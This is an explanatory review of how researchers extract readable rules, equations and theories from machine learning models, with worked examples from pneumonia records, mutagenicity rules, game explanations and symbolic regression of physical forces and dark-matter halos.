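# Extracting human-readable theories and theorems from transparent machine learning models

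## What counts as a theory or theorem extracted from a model?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes numbers that describe a case, such as a patient's test results or the pixels of an image, and returns a prediction. Researchers examine trained models and try to write down what they find as rules, equations, algorithms, plain-language explanations, mathematical conjectures, and sometimes proofs. Any such result is an extracted statement.

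Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that if a model beats every human-designed tool in a scientific field, such as protein folding, it probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know. Researchers hope to extract that knowledge. Whether they can, and in what form, depends first on what a trained model contains.

### Weights and activations

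Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, work through a small case with real grades from Portuguese schools, which mark from 0 to 20. An imaginary researcher wants to know how language skill and mathematical skill go together, and fits a straight line:

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

Both fitted numbers can be interpreted in terms of students' grades. A student with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55 has an expected maths grade of 10.46, and each further point in Portuguese is associated with about 0.77 of a point more in maths (95% confidence interval: 0.63 to 0.91).

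The researcher then replaces the line with a small neural network and gives it every attribute in the data set. The mean squared error on students held back for testing drops from 16.0 to 8.9. (Some of that gain presumably comes from the extra attributes, since the line had only one to work with.) A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *a*, multiplies it by a table of numbers *W*, adds a list of offsets *b*, and passes each result through a fixed bending function σ:

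next *a* = σ(*W a* + *b*)

The entries of *W* are the weights, which set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. Training adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the prediction error. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* describes a trained AI model as essentially one particular setting of billions of these values. The activations are the lists *a* that each layer produces as an input passes through the model. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

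Nobody can say what a single weight in the grade network stands for, because a large value in the first table might raise the predicted grade, lower it or do nothing, depending on the other weights. Freiesleben and colleagues call models like the straight line "elementwise representational" because every variable, relation and parameter in them corresponds to something in the world. Neural networks generally lack this property.

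### From written laws to weights

For most of the history of science, people wrote hypotheses themselves, so nobody had to extract them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) explains why they preferred formal languages. A symbol in logic or mathematics has a stated meaning that does not depend on the calculation it appears in, so other people can check a claim for consistency, derive consequences from it and pass it on. Logic is suited to describing entities and relations. Probability expresses how strongly to believe a claim that evidence supports but does not settle. A few lines of equations can cover an enormous number of observations and yield predictions for circumstances that nobody has examined.

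Early machine discovery programs produced statements directly, in the same languages. Meta-DENDRAL, part of a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s, learned rules for interpreting mass spectra, the fragment patterns from which chemists infer a molecule's structure. BACON searched for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities, and recovered the forms of well-known physical laws.

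Neural networks spread one concept over many weights, and a single weight may contribute to many concepts. DeepMind's protein-structure model, AlphaFold 2, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, but as King points out, it does not derive them from any compact theory of folding.

It does not follow that there is nothing compact to find. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients*, considers networks that sort inputs into two classes, and writes such a network as

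F(x) = sigmoid(φ(g(x)))

Here g is a short formula that a person could read, φ is a complicated but reversible transformation, and the sigmoid converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a network that classifies points as inside or outside a circle only needs to compute g = x² + y². But it might instead compute g³ + g, spread over thousands of weights, and classify the points just as well. The network still contains the readable concept g, but φ makes it hard to see. Symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits given numbers, is one way to recover it.

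### Two senses of transparency

A model can be transparent because someone built it that way. The standard example is the generalized additive model, which Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, write as

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a curve in one variable, so plotting the curves shows completely how the model predicts. Such a model is transparent by design. Gao and colleagues usefully restrict this label to models whose readable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing those parts changes the prediction.

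Other models are opaque when training ends, and researchers reverse-engineer them to decode some of their workings. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses, going back if they fail. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network's parts carry out its computation. *Mechanistic?* (2024) traces the term to the researcher Chris Olah. An early definition compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. But a network, unlike a compiled program, never had source code, so there is no guarantee that a readable version exists.

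The two senses differ in where errors can arise. An additive model's explanation is the computation itself, whereas a reverse-engineered account is separate from the network and may not match it. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a few active features at a time, and it reproduces that activity only approximately. Faithfulness is how closely an extracted statement matches what the model computes.

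Many models fall between the two. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. That restriction can reduce accuracy, so some designers add a side channel through which unnamed information also reaches the answer. Gao and colleagues still count these hybrids as transparent by design, with some loss of fidelity. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats the distinction as a spectrum, which seems more accurate.

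### What people write down

Extracted statements come in six main kinds. Except where a source appears, the examples are made up.

- A rule: if the tumour is larger than 3 cm and the patient is over 60, predict high risk.
- An equation: the straight line for maths grades from Freiesleben and colleagues.
- A program: to add two hours on a clock face, turn each into an angle, add the angles and read off the hour.
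- A plain-language explanation: one unit in an image network responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees (a real unit, which Freiesleben and colleagues use to show that units rarely stand for one concept).
- A conjecture: for every knot of a certain type, one numerical property never exceeds twice another.
- A theorem: this network returns the larger of its two inputs whenever both are whole numbers below 64.

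None of these is yet a theory. A theory is a compact set of statements that explains many observations and predicts new ones. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews the philosophical literature and finds no agreed account of explanation, but a growing agreement that good explanations use few principles to cover many observations. The grade equation is short but covers very little. Such equations may still be valuable. King notes that Kepler's laws were valuable before Newton's mechanics explained them, as was Balmer's formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen before quantum mechanics.

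The word "theorem" also covers two kinds of result. The first is a proved statement about what a given network, or a class of networks, does on stated inputs. A compact proof establishes such a statement with far less work than checking every input. The second is a theorem of ordinary mathematics that someone conjectured after seeing a pattern in a model, though the theorem itself does not mention a network.

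### True of the model, true of the world

Suppose a fruit wholesaler trains a model to predict which crates of apples will spoil within a week from the storage temperature, the days since picking and the colour of the crate. One supplier, which happens to use blue crates, picks its apples too late, so they arrive overripe. Nobody records ripeness. An analyst finds that changing the crate colour in the model from white to blue, with the other inputs fixed, raises the predicted risk from 10% to 30%. The analyst writes, "Blue crates make apples spoil sooner."

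The statement that crate colour determines how fast apples spoil correctly describes what drives the model's predictions, but it is false of apples, because repainting the crates would not change how fast the fruit rots. The statement "Overripe apples spoil sooner" is true of apples but wrong about the model, which has no input for ripeness and uses only crate colour. If the supplier switches to white crates, a reader can predict from the crate statement that the model will start to miss bad fruit, and from the ripeness statement that the fruit will go bad anyway.

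The crate statement would have been true if worded as "In these records, apples in blue crates spoiled more often." Freiesleben and colleagues stress that, without additional assumptions, this kind of analysis reveals associations, not causes. They also distinguish between auditing a model and learning about the phenomenon behind the data, two tasks that researchers often conflate. An auditor deciding whether to trust the apple model needs the statement about crates, while a grower needs the one about ripeness.

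In real networks too, a law can be true of the system a network predicts but false as a description of the network itself. Posner and colleagues cite experiments in which Vafa and others trained networks on planetary orbits. The networks predicted the trajectories accurately, but probing found no Newtonian mechanics in them.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes "microscope AI", in which people train a predictive model, study what it has learned about the data, and make the decisions themselves. The proposal builds on a passage the overview quotes from Olah, who compared a neural network to a telescope that teaches us something about itself but, more remarkably, about the stars. The analogy is useful but limited, because astronomers understand their optics well enough to tell a star from a scratch on the lens, and nobody understands a large network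 that well. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) seems right to treat a mechanism found in a model as first of all a source of hypotheses about the world, because the model may get its answers by a different route from the process that produced the data.

### Three tests of standing alone

If extracted statements begin as hypotheses, some of them may later outgrow the model. Three questions help to tell which.

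One test is whether people can use the statement without running the model. Anyone can work out the grade equation by hand, but the remark about the unit that responds to cats, cars and bees is useless without the network because it describes only that network.

One test of an extracted statement is whether it has independent support, meaning evidence or proof that does not rest on the model it came from. For claims about nature, Hu and colleagues list behavioural experiments, new data sets, interventions and measurements from the relevant field. For mathematical claims, a proof is enough. These kinds of support are not interchangeable because, as King observes, a proof can show that a conclusion follows from a mathematical model but not that the model describes the physical world. Philosophers disagree about how much we can infer about the world from a model, and some hold that a network's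 parameters are only instruments for prediction.

One test of an extracted theory or theorem is whether a person can understand it. Wetzel says this depends on familiar building blocks, limited complexity, and context. For example, the central formula of particle physics fits on a coffee mug in its shortest form, but it means nothing to a reader who does not know what such formulas are for. Whether a formula is understandable therefore depends on the reader as well as on its length.

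A statement can pass one test and fail another:

| Statement | Usable with the model off? | Independent support? | Understandable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue crates make apples spoil sooner | Yes | No: repainting the crates changes nothing | Yes |
| One unit responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees | No | No: all the evidence comes from the network | Yes |
| A 40-page formula for spoilage that holds up on the next three harvests | Yes | Yes | No |
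| Overripe apples spoil sooner | Yes | Yes: storage trials confirm it | Yes |

The three tests do not require a statement to describe the model faithfully. The ripeness statement passes all of them even though it misdescribes the model. An analyst who misread the model and guessed at ripeness would still have discovered something about apples.

### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians debated much of this before deep learning. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided the profession into two cultures. Data modellers, 98% of statisticians by Breiman's estimate, assume the data come from a process of known form, such as a linear equation plus noise, then estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. Algorithmic modellers, the other 2%, treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts new cases well.

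Breiman complained that most statisticians drew conclusions about their model's mechanism and kept forgetting that these were not conclusions about nature's. His complaint also applies to models that anyone can read. Suppose we want the best linear equation that uses five of 30 candidate variables. About 140,000 sets of five are possible, and usually many of them fit within 1% of the best. Breiman gives three such equations as an illustration. All three are perfectly transparent, but two share only a single variable and the third shares none with either, so they cannot all correctly identify the variables that matter.

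More accurate models also tended to be harder to read. Breiman graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine the predictions of a hundred or so trees by majority vote, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why, arguing that the goal "is not interpretability, but accurate information".

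The best evidence for that advice is a data set of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables each. Logistic regression, the readable method, mispredicted survival in 17.4% of cases and ranked variables 7 and 11 as most important. A model with only those two had an error of 22.9%, worse than the 20.6% from predicting that every patient survives. The random forest's error was 12.3%. To find out which variables it relied on, Breiman scrambled each one in turn and measured how much the error rose. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and they were so closely correlated that a forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3%.

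So the opaque model yielded the better short statement, that variable 12 carries almost all the information about who survives. Anyone can use that statement without the forest, as Breiman did when he ran a logistic regression on variable 12 alone. Its error was 15.7%, lower than that of logistic regression on all 19 variables. This result supports the statement with a different model, but it comes from the same 155 patients.

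## What can people learn from models built to be readable?

People can read statements directly from a model that is transparent by design. With a random forest, by contrast, Breiman had to scramble variables one at a time to find out which ones its predictions depended on. How much people learn from a transparent model depends on the kind of model and on what they already know about the subject.

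### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that apply in order, so each case gets its prediction from the first rule whose condition it meets. The learning program chooses the conditions and the cut-off values. A small decision tree is often equivalent to a rule list.

King, Sternberg and Srinivasan (1995), in *Relating Chemical Activity to Structure*, compared several programs on the task of predicting which of 188 compounds cause mutations, a strong warning sign for cancer. One program produced a three-way tree, which reads as a list:

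1. If the compound has three or more fused rings, predict that it causes mutations.
2. Otherwise, if its LUMO energy is below −2.141, predict that it causes mutations.
3. Otherwise, predict that it does not.

LUMO energy, which chemists calculate from quantum mechanics, is the energy of a molecule's lowest empty electron orbital. The method was right about 88% of the time on compounds held back from training. Always guessing "causes mutations" would have been right 66% of the time.

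Anyone with the two measurements can apply this list by hand, but they have to read each line together with the lines above it. Line 2, for example, applies to compounds with low LUMO energy only if they have fewer than three fused rings. This hardly matters in a list of three rules, but the last rule in a list of fifty has forty-nine unstated exceptions.

Some of the knowledge in the list also existed before the program ran. Chemists had devised the fused-ring variable specifically for these compounds, and the program contributed by selecting it and combining it with a threshold.

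### Additive models and the asthma rule

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. Hospitals wanted such predictions so that they could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. The model has the form

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for pairs of variables

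The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of death, so a patient with a 10% risk has log-odds of about −2.2. A reader can view the 46 single-variable terms as graphs and the ten terms for pairs of variables as heat maps.

The curve for age is flat at −0.27 until about 50. It crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. Going from 50 to 86 therefore adds 0.62 to the log-odds of death, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9 (e^0.62), leaving aside the pair terms that involve age. The curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement, with its changes in activity and health insurance, might explain the jump at 67, but they suspect the one at 86 could be an artefact.

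Making the model readable didn't reduce its accuracy here. The usual measure of accuracy for such models is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher predicted risk than one who survived. The additive model scored 0.857, a random forest 0.846 and logistic regression 0.843. The differences are small, but they don't fit Breiman's view that accuracy and interpretability conflict.

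The term for asthma was negative. According to the model, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Researchers had met this pattern before, in a project of the mid-1990s, when a rule-learning program produced the statement

HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

The team asked doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data, according to the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma at once, often directly to intensive care. The care was so effective that these patients died less often than average.

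So the rule was true of the records, but the records measured the risk of death for asthmatic patients who received the usual aggressive care. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the risk without that care. A hospital that followed the rule would have withheld the care that made the rule true. Checking the model against more patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

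The 1990s project also included neural networks, which scored 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team decided not to use them on patients. The researchers knew several ways to correct for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that they could not see. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and the network might have learned to recommend sending them home.

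In the additive model, a doctor can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, which nobody had noticed in the earlier project. They suspected the same cause as with asthma. The odd shape of the heart-rate graph led them to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the hospitals had entered every normal rate as 0.

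Much of what people learned from this model was therefore about hospitals and record-keeping rather than pneumonia. They could learn it only because someone knew how hospitals treat asthma. A reader without that knowledge could have fully understood the graph and still drawn the wrong conclusion.

A model can also be too large to read. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Each term is as easy to read as the curve for age, but there are too many to read them all, so the researchers instead went through the largest terms for three patients.

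### Rules about the structure of molecules

Rule lists and additive models need a table with one column for each variable. Molecules fit poorly into such a table because they differ in how many atoms they have and how those atoms connect. King and colleagues calculated that a straightforward encoding of their mutation data would need 1,055,947 columns for 230 compounds.

Inductive logic programming avoids the table. The program receives positive and negative examples, together with background facts such as "atom 1 of compound 127 is a carbon" and "atoms 1 and 6 share an aromatic bond". It then searches for logical rules which, combined with the background facts, imply the positive examples and not the negative ones. (With real data, researchers usually let each rule get a few examples wrong.) Here is a rule that the program Progol learned about mutations:

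inactive(A) :- atm(A, C, c, 10, D), logp(A, B), lteq(B, 2.070).

In English, compound A does not cause mutations if it contains an aliphatic carbon atom (type 10) and its hydrophobicity, or tendency to avoid water, is at most 2.070. The letter C stands for any matching atom in the molecule, so the rule applies to molecules of every size.

The clearest success came from a smaller problem. King and colleagues describe 55 variants of an antibiotic that blocks an enzyme bacteria need to make DNA. An earlier program, Golem, learned nine rules for deciding which of two variants blocks the enzyme better. Its rankings were not significantly more accurate than those from linear regression, but the researchers deduced from the rules that two positions on the drug molecule sit partly buried in a water-repelling part of the enzyme. Other scientists had crystallised the enzyme together with drugs of this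 type, independently of Golem, and the crystal structures showed that the deduction was correct.

Results for the mutation rules were more mixed. Regression worked well for 188 of the compounds in the data but not for the other 42, which Srinivasan, Muggleton and colleagues (1996) treated separately in *Theories for mutagenicity*. Progol covered these 42 with a single rule, that a compound causes mutations if it contains a particular arrangement of a five-membered aromatic ring and a conjugated double bond. The rule's estimated accuracy was 83%, compared with 69% for always guessing "inactive". Stephen Muggleton's review *Scientific Knowledge Discovery Using Inductive Logic Programming* reports that experts judged the rule to be a new structural alert, the chemists' term for a molecular fragment that suggests a compound is dangerous.

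Five compounds called acenthrylenes were much less active than the chemists' regression predicted, so the chemists had added a special variable to flag them. Progol placed all five in a broader class of compounds that have a five-membered ring and a LUMO energy of at most −1.145. This description is more useful than the flag because chemists can test it on other compounds.

Chemists can use the alert without running Progol, by looking for the ring in a drawing of a molecule. It is less clear whether they should rely on it, because only 13 of the 42 compounds were active, which is little evidence for a chemical law. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the double bond should stabilise the ring, giving the compound more time to reach its target. This explanation is plausible, but they added it afterwards, and no experimental evidence comparable to the enzyme crystals supports it.

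The method also did not become dominant. King and colleagues admitted in 1995 that it was far from standard in chemistry laboratories, although the drug companies Pfizer and Rhône-Poulenc Rorer had shown interest. According to Muggleton's review, Progol rediscovered the three-dimensional binding patterns of two known types of drug in later blind tests with Pfizer. For predicting which molecules cause mutations, however, *From QSAR to deep learning* describes a move towards deep learning and other methods, partly because models built on structural alerts often fail on molecules unlike those in their training data.

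### Many readable models, one data set

King and colleagues also ran a tree-learning program on the 42 difficult compounds. It produced a theory even shorter than Progol's: a compound causes mutations if its hydrophobicity is below 1.195. This method was right 83% of the time too. Srinivasan and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner compound by compound and found that they disagreed on only two of the 42, with each learner right once.

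The two theories give very different accounts of the chemistry. To make a dangerous compound safe, someone following Progol's theory would break up the ring structure, while someone following the tree's theory would make the molecule more water-repelling. Both are easy to read, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same events. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models of some kind whose error comes within a chosen margin ε of the best:

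R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

Breiman's three regression equations belong to one such set, and which member a person happens to read is partly an accident of the search. Readability does nothing to prevent this, and probably makes it worse, since a clear rule is more persuasive than an opaque one. (The same problem arises for neural networks, where several algorithms can fit one network.)

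The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued for readable models in high-stakes decisions. She and her colleagues reply that researchers can study the whole set. For small decision trees, their software can list every tree within the chosen margin. People can then check whether a variable matters in all, some or none of the good trees. They can also choose among equally accurate models on other grounds, such as fairness or agreement with established science.

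This is a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness. It replaces "this model uses hydrophobicity" with "every good model of this kind uses hydrophobicity", which is a much stronger statement, but still only about the data. In the pneumonia study, asthma lowered the predicted risk in the rule learner, logistic regression and the additive model. A list of every accurate model for those patients would very likely have shown the same pattern in most of them, and following it as advice would still have been deadly. For the 42 compounds, testing a new molecule that contains Progol's ring but strongly repels water would settle the matter.

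### Extracting rules from an opaque network

Researchers can also obtain readable rules from a network that nobody built to be readable. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Train the network.
2. Run it on many inputs and record its predictions, ignoring the true answers.
3. Fit a decision tree or a logical formula to those predictions.
4. On fresh inputs, count how often the rules and the network agree.

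The count in step 4 is a measure of faithfulness, which this literature calls fidelity.

An influential early version was TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed in the 1990s. A tree-learning program normally runs short of data as the tree grows, because each split leaves fewer cases in every branch. When a branch had too few cases, TREPAN generated new inputs for it and used the network to classify them. Because the network can label any number of inputs, TREPAN was not limited to the cases in an existing dataset, such as a hospital's records.

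This method is still in use. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) trained a network to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements, then fitted a tree to it and converted the branches into 14 rules. The network was 94% accurate and the rules were 89% accurate. They then removed rules in various combinations, and a final set of four reached 92%. On a larger diabetes dataset, they cut 31 rules to eight, which were 73% accurate, compared with 77% for the network.

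Those accuracy figures don't show how closely the rules copy the networks. Suppose two classifiers choose between the same two answers, and one is right 77% of the time and the other 73%. They agree on 96% of cases if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, but on only 50% if their mistakes never overlap. For the tumour rules, the possible range is 86% to 98%. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity but don't include it in their final results, which list accuracy, complexity and running time.

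Alsowail and colleagues pruned some rules because accuracy rose without them. If a rule correctly reproduces one of the network's mistakes, removing it makes the list better at diagnosing tumours but worse at describing the network.

A different approach is to train the network so that a formula comes out easily. Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, require every input to be a concept with a name, such as "snow" or "tree", and push the network to use few of them. In a closely related design, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, do this with a penalty during training. The network gives each concept j a share αⱼ of its attention, with the shares adding up to 1, and training minimises

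prediction error + λ × H(α), where H(α) = −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ

The entropy H is zero when one concept has the entire share and largest when all concepts have equal shares. A larger λ therefore produces a network that relies on fewer concepts.

To get the formula, Barbiero and colleagues build a truth table by rounding each remaining concept to true or false for every example and writing the network's rounded answer beside them. Each row where the answer is "yes" becomes a conjunction, such as "snow and tree", and joining these conjunctions with "or" gives a formula for the whole class. In practice, they start with the conjunctions that cover the most examples and add more while accuracy improves.

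Ciravegna and colleagues give "snow and tree ↔ wolf" as an example of a formula that would expose a biased collection of photographs. It is a harmless version of the asthma rule, since it describes the pictures accurately but is wrong about wolves. They report that their networks can classify better than decision trees and other readable models, with shorter explanations. However, the formula doesn't capture everything, because the table contains only combinations that occur in the data and rounding treats a concept score of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. Someone also has to supply the concepts. For photographs, a separate network usually detects them, and that network remains opaque.

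Recent work has extended extraction to language models, using query-based algorithms to recover automata and simple logical rules. But the 2026 clinical study used 30 measurements and 569 tumours, similar in scale to datasets in use when TREPAN was built.

### Do people do better with the rules?

In 1988 the AI pioneer Donald Michie distinguished three grades of machine learning, the highest of which requires more than readability. A weak learner improves its predictions as it sees more data. A strong learner also produces a symbolic description of what it has learned. An ultra-strong learner produces a description that people can learn from, so that they then perform the task better than if they had studied the data alone.

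Michie's standard is attractive because it is measurable. Chess programs of the period had already shown that symbolic rules can still be hard to understand. Decision-tree learners produced accurate rules for endgames, but the trees were so complicated that chess experts had difficulty following them.

In 2018, Muggleton and colleagues ran the first experiment that met the standard. People became better at classifying new cases after reading logical rules that a program had learned from examples. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues then asked, in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), whether such rules could also do harm. They compared the accuracy of people who had briefly studied an explanation with that of people who had learned without one.

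Participants played a game in which they took turns claiming cells on islands. A player won by claiming three cells on one island or three with the same resource. The game is equivalent to noughts and crosses but looks different, so everyone started without their usual habits from that game. In each test position, the participant chose between two highlighted moves. Some participants also received explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers generated from rules that a program called MIPlain had learned.

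MIPlain and an older program, MIGO, both learned how to win in two moves. In English, their rules come out roughly like this:

| Program | Rule for winning in two moves |
|---|---|
| MIGO | Choose a move after which your opponent cannot win at once, and after which every reply still lets you win at once |
| MIPlain | Choose a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none |

A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. Both rules are correct, but a player can apply MIPlain's by counting pairs, whereas MIGO's requires imagining every possible reply and looking for a winning answer to each.

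MIPlain's rule for a win in three moves is to make exactly one pair, which the opponent has to block, so that after the block the player can make two pairs and leave the opponent with none. Each clause is simple, but even a player who counts pairs has to hold two future boards in mind to use the rule.

Ai and colleagues predicted that explanations would help only inside a "cognitive window", which limits both how complex the rules are and how much a person has to keep in mind while applying them. The results supported this prediction. Participants whose explanations fell inside the window did significantly better than people who learned on their own, and those whose explanations fell outside it did significantly worse. The game has no noise, so bad data cannot explain the harm. Ai and colleagues attributed it to rules that left people too much to search through and offered no shortcuts.

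An accurate, readable rule does not necessarily give people knowledge. They may follow every line of an explanation and still do worse for having read it. The evidence comes from small games and brief study, and a chemist who spends a month with a rule might do better. Researchers have since tried something similar with strong chess players, using concepts from the network AlphaZero. MIPlain also did not find the helpful shortcut by itself, because Ai and colleagues gave it the idea of counting pairs before it started to learn.

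## How is an equation extracted from a trained neural network?

A program that searches for equations starts from building blocks that people choose, much as MIPlain started with the idea of counting pairs. In symbolic regression, the blocks are variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. Symbolic regression searches for both the shape of a formula and the numbers in it, whereas ordinary regression fixes the shape in advance, for example as a straight line, and fits only the numbers.

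Researchers extract an equation from a neural network by fitting a short formula to the outputs of the network, or of one part of it, much as TREPAN fitted a decision tree. They call this symbolic distillation.

### Searching for a formula

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, describe how a widely used program, PySR, carries out the search:

1. Set up several separate populations of formulas.
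2. Draw a few formulas from one population, usually two, and compare them on accuracy and length. The better one usually wins.
3. Copy the winner and mutate the copy by changing an operation, adding or removing a piece, or swapping a piece with another good formula.
4. After many such contests, simplify the formulas (x + x + x becomes 3x) and tune their constants.
5. Now and then, move formulas between populations, and go back to step 2.

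The length of a formula is the number of constants, variables and operations in it, although users can make an operation such as the sine count for more. PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each length. This list, the Pareto front, shows how much accuracy improves as formulas get longer.

Here is an invented example. Someone drops a ball, measures the distance d in metres that it has fallen after t seconds, and gets three candidates:

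| Formula | Length | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 7.4 × t | 3 | 1.9 m | – |
| d = 4.9 × t × t | 5 | 0.10 m | 1.47 |
| d = 4.9 × t × t + 0.1 × sin(7 × t) | 12 | 0.09 m | 0.015 |

The score is the one PySR uses to pick a single formula. It compares each candidate with the next shorter one:

score = log(shorter formula's error ÷ this formula's error) ÷ (difference in length)

For the middle formula, this is log(1.9 ÷ 0.10) ÷ 2 = 1.47. The longest formula has the smallest error, but its seven extra symbols reduce the error by only a centimetre and probably fit noise in the stopwatch readings. PySR would choose d = 4.9 × t × t.

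Real lists often have a similar bend. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments with an inverse-square force, the error fell from 0.0260 at length 16 to 0.0128 at length 18, but only to 0.0125 at length 20. PySR chose the formula of length 18, which had the right form.

However, the score is a convention, and the formula at the bend may not be true. As King points out, many formulas may fit a small or noisy data set equally well, which is Breiman's Rashomon problem. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, warn that allowing too few operations can exclude the right formula, while allowing too many can make the search unmanageable or encourage formulas that fit noise. They also report that participants at a Royal Society meeting in April 2025 considered average error an insufficient test, because a formula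 can fit well between the data points and be badly wrong outside their range.

### Giving the network parts that match the physics

Symbolic regression works poorly with many variables, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) introduced distillation from physically structured networks largely to get around this. Suppose a quantity depends on 100 objects through an inner formula g, applied to each object, and an outer formula f, applied to the sum of the results. If each formula has a billion candidates, searching for both together means trying 10¹⁸ combinations. A network with one part for f and another for g lets researchers fit the two formulas separately, which means trying only two billion candidates.

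For systems of moving bodies, Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network, which works in three stages:

1. A message function takes the properties of two bodies, such as their positions and masses, and returns a list of numbers called a message.
2. The network adds up all the messages that one body receives.
3. An update function takes this sum and the receiving body's own properties, and predicts its acceleration.

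The stages correspond to Newtonian mechanics, in which the forces from individual bodies add up to a net force, and the acceleration is the net force divided by the mass. But the training data contain only accelerations, so the network has to learn what to put in the messages.

There is a mathematical reason to expect forces there. Forces add, so if the network predicts correctly both for single neighbours and for several at once, the update function u must satisfy, for a given receiving body,

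u(message 1 + message 2) = u(message 1) + u(message 2)

That makes u linear in the messages. If a message also has as many components as a force (two in 2D, three in 3D), u is invertible, and each message must be the true force up to some rotation or stretching of the axes. With 100 components, u is not invertible, so the argument fails.

The experiments agree. Cranmer and colleagues simulated groups of four or eight particles and measured how well the true forces accounted for the messages, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and about 0 for no relationship. For an inverse-square force in two dimensions, R² was 0.004 when messages had 100 unrestricted components and 0.993 when they had two. From a network trained on the three-dimensional version, symbolic regression then produced

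message ≈ (0.021 Δx − 0.077 Δy) × m₂ ÷ r³

Here Δx and Δy are the separations of the two bodies along two axes, r is the distance between them and m₂ is the mass of the body that exerts the pull. Δx ÷ r only gives a direction, so the remaining factor is m₂ ÷ r², the inverse-square law along a tilted axis.

The formula omits m₁, the mass of the receiving body, although the force between two bodies depends on both masses. Tan and colleagues found the same omission in their own formulas and explain that the message function can compute accelerations instead of forces, in which case the update function just passes on their sum. Both arrangements give identical predictions, so training favours neither. A physicist would recognise the formula as an acceleration, but a reader who knew no mechanics might conclude that the force between two bodies depends on only one of their masses.

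Networks that sort inputs into two classes need a different method. In Wetzel's notation, such a network hides a readable concept g behind a complicated transformation φ, so a formula fitted to its output would have to reproduce φ as well. Wetzel fits the gradients instead, meaning the direction in which a small change to the input alters the output fastest. By the chain rule,

∇φ(g) = φ′(g) × ∇g

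so φ affects the length of the gradient but leaves it parallel to the gradient of g. In the circle example, x² + y² and its disguised version g³ + g both have gradients that point straight out from the centre. A search for formulas whose gradients line up with the network's can therefore find the readable concept without ever describing φ.

### A new formula for dark matter

Force laws are a test of the method because the correct formulas are already known. Cranmer and colleagues also tried it on a cosmology problem for which nobody knew an exact formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos. The goal was to use the properties of a halo and its neighbours to predict the halo's overdensity δ, which measures how much more matter there is at its location than on average. The data were 215,854 halos from a computer simulation of the universe.

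After training, only one component of the messages carried information. Symbolic regression on that component and on the update function gave

δ = C₁ + e ÷ (C₂ + C₃M)

e = sum over neighbours of (C₄ + Mⱼ) ÷ (C₅ + (C₆dⱼ)^C₇)

M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ and dⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbour, and the Cs are fitted constants. The formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a simple formula that scientists designed by hand. Neighbours count for less the farther away they are, which makes physical sense. Cranmer and colleagues said other features of the formula were less clear to them.

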